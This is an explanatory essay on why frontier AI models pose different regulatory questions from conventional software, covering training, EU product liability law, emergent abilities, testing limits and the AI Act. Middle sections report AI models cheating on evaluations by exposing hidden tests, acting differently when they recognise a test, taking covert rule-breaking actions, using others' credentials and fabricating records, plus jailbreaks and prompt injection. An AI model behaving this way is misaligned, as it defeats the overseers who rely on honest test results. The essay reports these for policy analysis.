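# Why frontier AI models raise different policy questions from earlier software

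## How earlier software was made and regulated, and how a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the model can do many distinct tasks and that companies can build it into many products, whatever its developer intended. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are all software, and for decades lawmakers mostly left software alone until it hurt someone. Since about 2023, however, governments in the United States and the European Union have written or proposed rules specifically for frontier models. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts, a 2023 US executive order used the term "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the two terms do not cover quite the same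 things.

Whether special rules for frontier AI models make sense depends on whether the models differ from earlier software in ways that matter to the law. Much of the disagreement comes from how developers make each.

### Writing a program

To make a conventional program, such as one for payroll, a company first sets out the requirements: the program must calculate gross pay from hours, withhold tax at the current rates and print a payslip. Programmers then write source code to meet them, instruction by instruction. Testers run cases whose correct answers they already know, such as the exact tax to withhold from an employee with a given salary and two children in a given tax year. If the figure is wrong, a programmer finds the responsible lines, changes them and runs the tests again. Once enough tests pass, the company releases the program. As users report problems, it sends out patches,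 which are small replacements for faulty code.

Many software teams work out the requirements as they go, and plenty of commercial programs never had a full written specification. Large programs also contain interactions that nobody foresaw, which attackers find and exploit. Still, a person generally put each instruction there for a reason, and an engineer who finds a fault can usually trace it to particular lines of code.

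Nearly all the cost of earlier software comes before the first sale. Each additional copy costs almost nothing to make, and customers traditionally run it on machines they already own. Cloud software shifts the running cost to the vendor, but for something like payroll software that cost is small.

### Training a model

The developer of a frontier model, the company that trains it, first gathers an enormous body of text and computer code, and often images and sound. It filters this data and splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model begins as a fixed mathematical structure with adjustable numbers, called weights, set to random values. In the main training run, the model receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next, calculates how much each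 weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Programmers write the training program, but the model's abilities are in its weights, which are produced by training rather than written by anyone. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) remark on how broad these abilities are given how simple the training objective is, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies.

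Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb puts it at

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the corrections. An illustrative model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. (Some models use only part of their weights on each token, and then $N$ counts only the part in use.) A run of that size occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, at a price that few companies can pay.

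The main training run produces a model that continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Further training, called post-training, shapes its behaviour and adds skills. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, rewards answers that human raters prefer and correct solutions to mathematics or coding problems, and trains it to refuse certain requests. Testers inside and outside the company then evaluate the model with question sets and practical tasks, and try to get it to do things it should refuse. They have no full list of requirements to check against, so they sample its behaviour, which proves less than the payroll tests do.

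The developer can then keep the weights to itself and offer the model through a chatbot or an API (a channel through which other companies' programs send requests to the model). Or it can release the model with "open weights", which means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether for outsiders or inside the developer's own company. A company that puts the model to use in a product or an organisation is a deployer, and it may also be the developer.

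Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. At roughly two operations per weight per token, a 1,000-token reply from the illustrative model takes about $10^{15}$ operations, a tiny fraction of what the training run takes. Anderljung and colleagues call inference "vastly cheaper" than training, but they also point out that frontier models seldom run on consumer-grade machines. Someone therefore usually has to pay for data-centre chips each time a model is used.

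A frontier model's weights are stored as a file, which costs about as little to copy as any other large file. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, researchers could apply for access to the weights. Within a week, according to the same white paper, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. A frontier model is therefore expensive to make, cheap to copy and moderately expensive to run, whereas payroll software is cheap both to copy and to run. This combination matters for policy because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

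When a frontier model gives dangerous advice, there is usually no faulty line of code to fix, as there might be in earlier software. The developer can train the model further, change its standing instructions, or put filters around it, and then test again to see whether the change worked and what else it altered. Users can also get a model to do things after release that the developer had not seen it do, sometimes just by wording a request better, which would not give a payroll program new functions. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways to do this, including fine-tuning (in which a customer updates the weights with data from a particular task), prompting the model to work through a problem step by step, and connecting it to a search engine or a calculator.

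### What the law has asked of ordinary software

In the United States and Europe, a company has never needed an agency's approval to sell a spreadsheet. Ordinary software has mostly faced ex post rules, which apply after harm, rather than ex ante rules, which apply before release. These ex post rules are contract, negligence and consumer protection law, and laws on particular uses such as lending or the handling of personal data. There are exceptions. For example, the US government long controlled the export of encryption software, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 introduces security requirements for most software products, though manufacturers largely assess their own compliance.

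The ex post rules had little force in practice, because software companies license their programs instead of selling them, and the licence typically provides the program "as is", disclaims warranties and caps damages at the licence fee. US courts have often upheld such terms. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor had submitted a bid $1.95 million too low and blamed a bug in its bidding program. The Supreme Court of Washington State enforced the licence's cap on damages. Buyers could not easily avoid such terms by suing in tort, since most US states don't allow tort claims against the maker of a defective product for purely financial losses. Disclaimers protect vendors less against claims for physical injury, but people bringing those claims faced the question of whether software was a "product" at all.

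In some sectors where software failures can kill people, regulators check the software before it is used. In aviation the main standard is DO-178C, which US and European authorities accept as a way to show that airborne software is fit for certification. The applicant states what the software does in the aircraft and assigns it one of five levels based on how severe the effects of a failure would be, from no effect to catastrophic. The level determines what evidence is required. At the highest level, every requirement must trace to code and tests, the tests must exercise every decision in the code, and the applicant must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration starts from the manufacturer's statement of intended use. Depending on the risk, it then asks for evidence that the device is safe and effective for that use, or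 that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Many low-risk devices need no review.

Both procedures compare evidence with a stated function, so they depend on that function being stated correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software, acting on readings from a single faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. By most accounts, the code met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. A regulator applying either procedure to a frontier model would have trouble before the comparison began, because someone would first have to state what the model is for.

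### Software becomes a product in the EU

Liability law for software is changing, at least in Europe. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a 1985 law that already made producers pay for defective products without proof of fault, but it had become unclear which new technologies counted as products. The new directive defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that software counts however it is supplied, including through the cloud or by subscription, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

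Under Article 15, no contract term can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that software companies can no longer control this risk through their terms of service.

Parts of the directive fit trained models rather well. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release, and a recital says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that what is to be presumed is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. This could matter a great deal for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, because the injured person cannot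 point to a faulty line of code and quite possibly the developer cannot either.

The directive also partly settles how responsibility is divided between developer and deployer. If a defective model makes the product around it defective, and the product's maker authorised the model's integration, the injured person can claim against the makers of both. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also becomes a manufacturer, so a company that heavily fine-tunes an open-weights model and sells the result may well count as one. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but "commercial" can include supply free of charge, so a company that publishes weights to win customers should probably not count on the exemption.

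Developers have one defence that may make claims harder to win. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, either at release or while the manufacturer still controlled the product. A developer could argue that no known test would have revealed the behaviour. The recital on unexpected behaviour weighs against that argument, but recitals only guide interpretation, and courts will have to decide how to reconcile it with the defence. The defence seems weaker for a model that the developer hosts and can still update, because knowledge gained throughout that period counts. It also varies by country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

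The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern products placed on the market before 9 December, so a frontier model released in October 2026 stays under them. Many summaries say the directive applies "after 9 December", which was the original wording and would have left a product released on 9 December under neither law. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction, which was published in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026.

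An EU directive takes effect through national law, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing this one. With under four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public movement. Germany has since finished, publishing its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the directive alone and has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret consistently with the directive as far as possible.

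The directive also excludes many claims. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Financial loss alone is not covered, so the contractor with the faulty bid would lose under the new rules too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the point to AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as purchases on a user's behalf. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an agent causes, and the directive would not change this, because it makes the company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to persons but not for lost money.

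The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive and then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to deployer. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the centrist groups supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen are now divided over whether to bring such rules back. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member arguing for the rules.

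Britain is considering a similar change but is at an earlier stage. On 8 October 2026, its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products under strict liability. It expects to report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

All this makes "ordinary software" a changing point of comparison. It also weakens one argument for treating frontier models differently, since general product law can now make a developer liable for some kinds of software behaviour that it never intended. Liability works badly for harm so large that no company could pay for it, or harm that a claimant cannot trace to a particular product. The case for separate rules on frontier models relies heavily on such harms.

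### The claim that frontier models are fundamentally different

Anderljung and colleagues make that case in its best-known form. They name three problems which, they argue, make the regulation of frontier models "fundamentally different from the regulation of other software", and from that of most other AI models as well:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably, during development or after release, and go undetected.
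- **Deployment safety.** Developers cannot reliably prevent a model in use from causing harm, partly because users keep finding ways around the safeguards.
- **Proliferation.** Capabilities spread quickly, through open weights, theft or imitation, to people whom no regulator can hold to account.

The problems make each other worse. If a developer publishes weights without knowing that the model has a dangerous capability, it cannot recall the copies once someone discovers the capability. The white paper concludes that rules for particular sectors are useful but insufficient, because the people who do harm may be outside the regulated sectors, and that regulation must also cover development. It proposes safety standards, reports to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

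There are three reasons to be careful with the claim. The white paper defines frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, so the definition assumes part of the conclusion. Defining them by capability alone would leave open whether they need special rules. The paper's argument, made in 2023, was also about the future, since its authors thought the models then in use did not yet appear to pose risks that severe. Finally, some of its authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary of the white paper under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager themselves say that suspicion of industry bias is healthy.

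The more substantive doubt is that ordinary software has versions of all three problems. The Heartbleed flaw went undetected for two years in a program that protected much of the web's traffic. Criminals misuse legitimate remote-access tools, and pirated copies of commercial programs are common. Governments did not respond to these problems by licensing programmers. So the difference might be one of degree, which may or may not justify a different kind of law.

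The claim that frontier models raise different policy questions rests on several separable properties: training in place of specification, generality, the cost of production, use for both attack and defence, and the ease of copying and altering weights. Each needs its own comparison with earlier software. Where a difference holds up, the next question is whether it changes what the law applies to, who falls under it, what counts as deployment or who should set the rules.

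## Behaviour that is trained rather than specified

A regulator cannot check a frontier model against a specification as it would check flight-control software. Developers write documents that describe how a model should behave, and they train the model on them. But a rule such as one against deceiving users doesn't determine the correct output for every request, and no inspector can identify the weights that implement it.

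*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving frontier models in roughly the way that the US Federal Aviation Administration approves types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, the regulator would list requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. Aviation regulators mostly have such a list and reliable tests before they start. For frontier models, the proposal says the main obstacles include drawing up a list complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready and designing experiments that reliably show it meets each requirement.

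People who call models unpredictable may be making any of three separate claims: that capabilities are hard to predict before training, hard to find by testing, or hard to restrict after release. A developer might correctly predict that its next model will be good at finding security flaws, confirm this in tests, and still be unable to stop some customers from using that skill to break into computer systems. Anderljung and colleagues describe an "unexpected capabilities" problem, which combines prediction and testing, and a "deployment safety" problem, which is mainly about restriction.

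### Predicting capabilities before training

A model's overall error, or loss, is very predictable. It measures how badly the model predicts the next token across a broad sample of text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how loss falls as developers increase the number of weights, the data and the training compute together. Each tenfold increase in these resources cuts the loss by about the same percentage, a power law that holds over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate how much a larger run will lower the loss before paying for it, which makes the investment less risky.

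Single skills improve much less regularly with size than the loss does. In the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's language models of 2020, no model with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit addition right as much as 1% of the time. The 13-billion model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion model 80%. A family of Google models for writing programs barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, and then the share of attempts that solved a problem rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, since a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Three-digit addition is a tiny part of all text, so a model can learn it without any visible effect on the loss.

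A regulator who knew the size of a planned training run could use scaling laws to forecast the model's loss quite well. But the regulator wants to know whether the model will have a particular dangerous capability, and scaling laws don't predict that.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of these apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models' answers.

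Suppose a task has $L$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the scorer gives credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent,

$$P(\text{success}) \approx p^L$$

If a task has 30 steps, a model that is right 90% of the time on each step completes the whole task about 4% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds about 21% of the time, and at 99% about 74%. Accuracy on each step has improved gradually, but a chart of completed tasks shows a sudden jump from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding. Measuring only completed tasks also understates the ability of small models. At 80% per step, a model would succeed about once in 800 attempts, so a test with 100 questions would probably record zero.

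Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions. They also produced similar jumps in image models by choosing a scoring rule with a sharp enough cutoff.

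The result seems right for a good share of the reported cases. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further and suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about capabilities appearing suddenly. The paper doesn't claim this, and it states that language models may still have emergent abilities.

Later experiments suggest that some abilities do appear suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two broad exam-style tests, using smooth scores as well as strict ones. On every score, performance rose sharply only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to do addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score, so the same training method could produce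 quite different levels of skill by chance. Addition is very different from what frontier models do, and it's unclear how far this finding applies to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the jumps but not all.

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case, the regulator would still face much of the problem, because harm often depends on whether the whole task is completed. An attempted break-in that goes wrong at step 29 of 30 has still failed, so the all-or-nothing score that exaggerates the jump in ability is also the score closest to what the regulator cares about.

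Their result does offer a way to forecast. A developer could measure accuracy per step in smaller models, extrapolate it, and calculate when complete success becomes likely. The measurements must be precise, because raising accuracy per step from 97% to 99% raises the chance of completing the whole task from 40% to 74%. The method also assumes that the steps are independent, which the authors acknowledge is false. A model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and would do better than the formula predicts. Most importantly, the method can only forecast skills that someone has chosen to measure in advance.

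### Finding capabilities by testing

Developers have missed skills like this before. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. During training, OpenAI unexpectedly found that the model could speak Italian and write Python. After release, it learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript.

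A model adapted for a narrow product may keep its broader abilities. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but as Ganguli and colleagues recount, players found inputs that made it discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. Failures can also stay hidden for a long time. Anderljung and colleagues mention a user who found, years after GPT-3's first release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

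For a failure that testers know to look for, statistics limit how much a clean result can prove. Suppose they run $n$ independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that upper limit, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, but the test hasn't shown that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need 300 million trials without a failure, and someone would have to grade the answers. Strictly speaking, they would have to start again whenever the developer updated the model.

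This is the favourable case, in which the trials are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. Attackers, however, search for wordings that work. Once one of them posts a successful wording online, the model may fail almost every time someone uses it, however rare that wording was in ordinary traffic. Even an unskilled attacker who repeats a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries.

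Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves in practice. A model may refuse a request at first, then comply after the user has changed the context over many messages. There are far more possible conversations than possible opening requests, so any feasible set of tests covers an even smaller share of them.

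### One model, three measurements

A capability can be hard to measure precisely even when everyone agrees to measure it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reports a "50% time horizon". eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person, not by how long the model can run.

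GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same test setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
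|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That interval is wide, but a regulator could still have used it.

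None of the treatments is obviously correct. When a model cheats, the result doesn't show whether it can do the task, and finding a flaw in the test may take considerable skill. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which is the sort of smooth general trend that Ganguli and colleagues describe. METR's judgement was probably reasonable, but it rested on much weaker evidence than an aircraft manufacturer has to produce.

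OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the product behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote diesel software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Frontier models can also behave differently in tests than in use, but without anyone intending it.

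"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The term need not imply consciousness, and researchers often measure it by counting how frequently the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from one experimental training run. The share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The run aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the increase was apparently a by-product of making the model more capable.

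This was one run, and the count misses cases where the model recognised a test but didn't write that down. But the researchers also found, in experiments on OpenAI's o3 model, that reasoning about being tested caused it to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it thinks it is being tested.

More recent evidence suggests that models can also behave worse in tests than in real use, so a regulator can't treat test results as a best case. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use,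 by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

This may be because the models misjudged the purpose of the test. Their reasoning mentioned a test in at least 57% of the test cases, compared with at most 23.5% of the real ones. When the model correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and that it should therefore ignore the warning, it succeeded in only 22.8%. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models is a small sample. Still, if test scores can be wrong in either direction, no simple correction will fix them.

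Newer models seem to respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post based on a couple of days' work, reports the effect of adding one line telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's rate of taking forbidden shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version (57% against 53%). The author calls the findings very tentative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of US models within a few months.

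METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found its visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to disclose it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

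Researchers first exposed Volkswagen's emissions by measuring its cars on the road, and AI developers are trying something comparable. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI wrote on 3 December 2026 that it wants assurance "across far more situations than we can ever test". It now combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with AI agents that search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents found failures such as models using other people's credentials to complete a task and models fabricating records. This kind of search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it happens in real use, and how much the agents find depends on the computing power and access OpenAI gives them.

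### Restricting a model after release

An engineer can read a patch to a conventional program and confirm that the faulty code path is gone. A developer who uses further training or filtering to correct a model's behaviour cannot have that kind of certainty.

Further training changes how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but it does not reliably remove the underlying capability. In a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, researchers trained two models to apply written rules against deceptive or covert actions, then tested them in 26 settings that differed from the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in a smaller model, o4-mini. Some of this large improvement may come from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated, which rose in both models over the same training.

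The researchers then gave o4-mini more training in ordinary skills such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the earlier 8.7%, and it began to treat the rules as slightly less binding, although nobody had changed them. An engineer who adds a feature to conventional software can usually check whether the code for an existing safeguard has changed, but a developer who updates a model has to measure all its restrictions again.

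A filter is a separate program, often another AI model, that reads requests and answers and blocks some of them. It is closer to a patch because the developer can update it without changing the weights. But it has to judge a request from the text alone, and Anderljung and colleagues note that the harm in a model's output may depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see. The same persuasive text could serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. A stricter filter stops more misuse but also more legitimate work. With 100 million legitimate requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of them would block 100,000 a day.

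Attackers also try to get past the filters by disguising requests, or by hiding instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email that tells an AI assistant to send out its user's private data. As developers respond to each method, attackers look for another. Governments have begun to take an interest in such failures, and in June 2026 the US government issued an order in response to a reported bypass of one model's safeguards. Developers can also restrict only the capabilities they know about, so any that testing has missed are likely to remain unrestricted.

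### Conventional programs also surprise their makers

Like Heartbleed, other serious flaws in ordinary software have gone unnoticed for years. In December 2021, companies around the world learned that an attacker could make Log4j, a widely used program for recording events, download and run malicious code just by getting it to record a certain string of text. The feature responsible had been there for about eight years. Patches can also go wrong. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed roughly 8.5 million Windows computers.

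The same limit on testing applies outside AI. Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. Regulators therefore also require evidence about the design and the code, as under DO-178C.

The main remaining difference between frontier models and earlier software is the evidence available about how they work. Once someone had reported the Log4j flaw, its maintainers could identify the feature responsible and disable it, though they needed several releases to do it properly, and anyone could read the changes. Frontier models cannot yet be inspected in a comparable way, so the evidence about them has to come almost entirely from testing. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman,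 West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) describes a field that once stacked building blocks and now has to study the behaviour of what it has made. Research into the internal workings of models may eventually make inspection possible, which would weaken the case for treating them differently. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers cannot yet say in general which changes in a model's behaviour reflect real changes in its internal mechanisms.

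Regulators can still approve a product that has no specification, as they already do with medicines. In 1937, a US company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. No engineer specifies everything a drug will do in the body, and doctors use some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. The regulator relies on trials in a sample of patients. These trials have the same statistical limits as tests of a model, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

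I think this would be a better precedent than aviation if developers and regulators accepted that approval is provisional. Anderljung and colleagues similarly recommend that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations and repeat their risk assessments when they learn something important after release. Treating approval as provisional would shift the legal question from whether a model meets its specification to whether the developer has tested it adequately, keeps monitoring it and can act on what it finds.

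The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug does not respond to signs that it is in a trial, and patients don't usually look for ways to make it dangerous. Regulators also approve a drug for stated conditions, which determine who should be in the trial and which benefits can justify the risks. The developer of a general-purpose model has no equivalent list.

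## General purpose: whether law should attach to the model, the application, the use or the company

Product and sector law usually starts from what a thing is for, which EU law calls its intended purpose. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI (European Union, 2024), defines this as the use the provider intends for an AI system, including the context and conditions of that use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that supplies the system under its own name.

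Software's intended purpose often determines whether a law applies to it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, while general-purpose software is not, even when used in a hospital. The intended purpose also determines what to test. If a maker claims that its software detects lung tumours, testers can check that claim using lung scans. It also helps courts divide blame, because a manufacturer is mainly responsible for the uses it stated or should have foreseen.

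This arrangement works poorly for a frontier model because its developer cannot usefully describe the model's purpose. "Answering questions and writing code" gives a tester almost nothing specific to test, and a list of every use would be endless. The developer can exclude medical use in its terms, but some doctors will use the model anyway. If nobody has stated a medical purpose, medical device law may not apply to anyone.

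### How the EU AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 to create a uniform legal framework for developing, marketing and using AI (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). The proposal regulated AI systems and sorted them by intended purpose. Its first article listed bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and emotion recognition (reproduced in Council of the EU, 2021). A system was high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed purpose, such as selecting job applicants, or if it was a safety component of certain regulated products.

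The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. That autumn, at least one comment to the Council of the EU was instead about whether a definition centred on software would miss AI built purely in hardware.

In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, drafted the AI Act's first provision on general-purpose systems. Supplying such a system would not in itself bring it under the Act, but whoever gave it a regulated purpose would become its provider and take on the duties. The rules would still depend on a system's intended purpose, but the whole burden would fall on companies that had not trained the model and could not inspect it.

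The governments had changed their position considerably by December 2022. The text they agreed applied an adapted version of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose, unless its provider had in good faith excluded all such uses in the instructions. ChatGPT didn't prompt the change. OpenAI had released it only six days earlier, and the governments had been working on the text for months. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for the providers of "foundation models", whatever product the model ended up in. France, Germany and Italy objected that November because they wanted binding rules for applications and codes of conduct for models. The deal of December 2023 kept binding rules for models but reserved the strictest for the most capable ones.

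In the final Act, the rules on AI systems still depend mostly on intended purpose, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The Act treats these models as components that become part of a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. It defines "placing on the market" as first making available "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", whereas the first article of the proposal mentioned only systems.

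Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-weights models. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this category depends on capability, which is presumed when training compute exceeds a set amount, and that the Commission can also consider factors such as the number of users.

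When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The company becomes the provider of the system and is responsible for its purpose, while the model's developer has to give the company the information it needs. Anyone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk one also becomes a provider.

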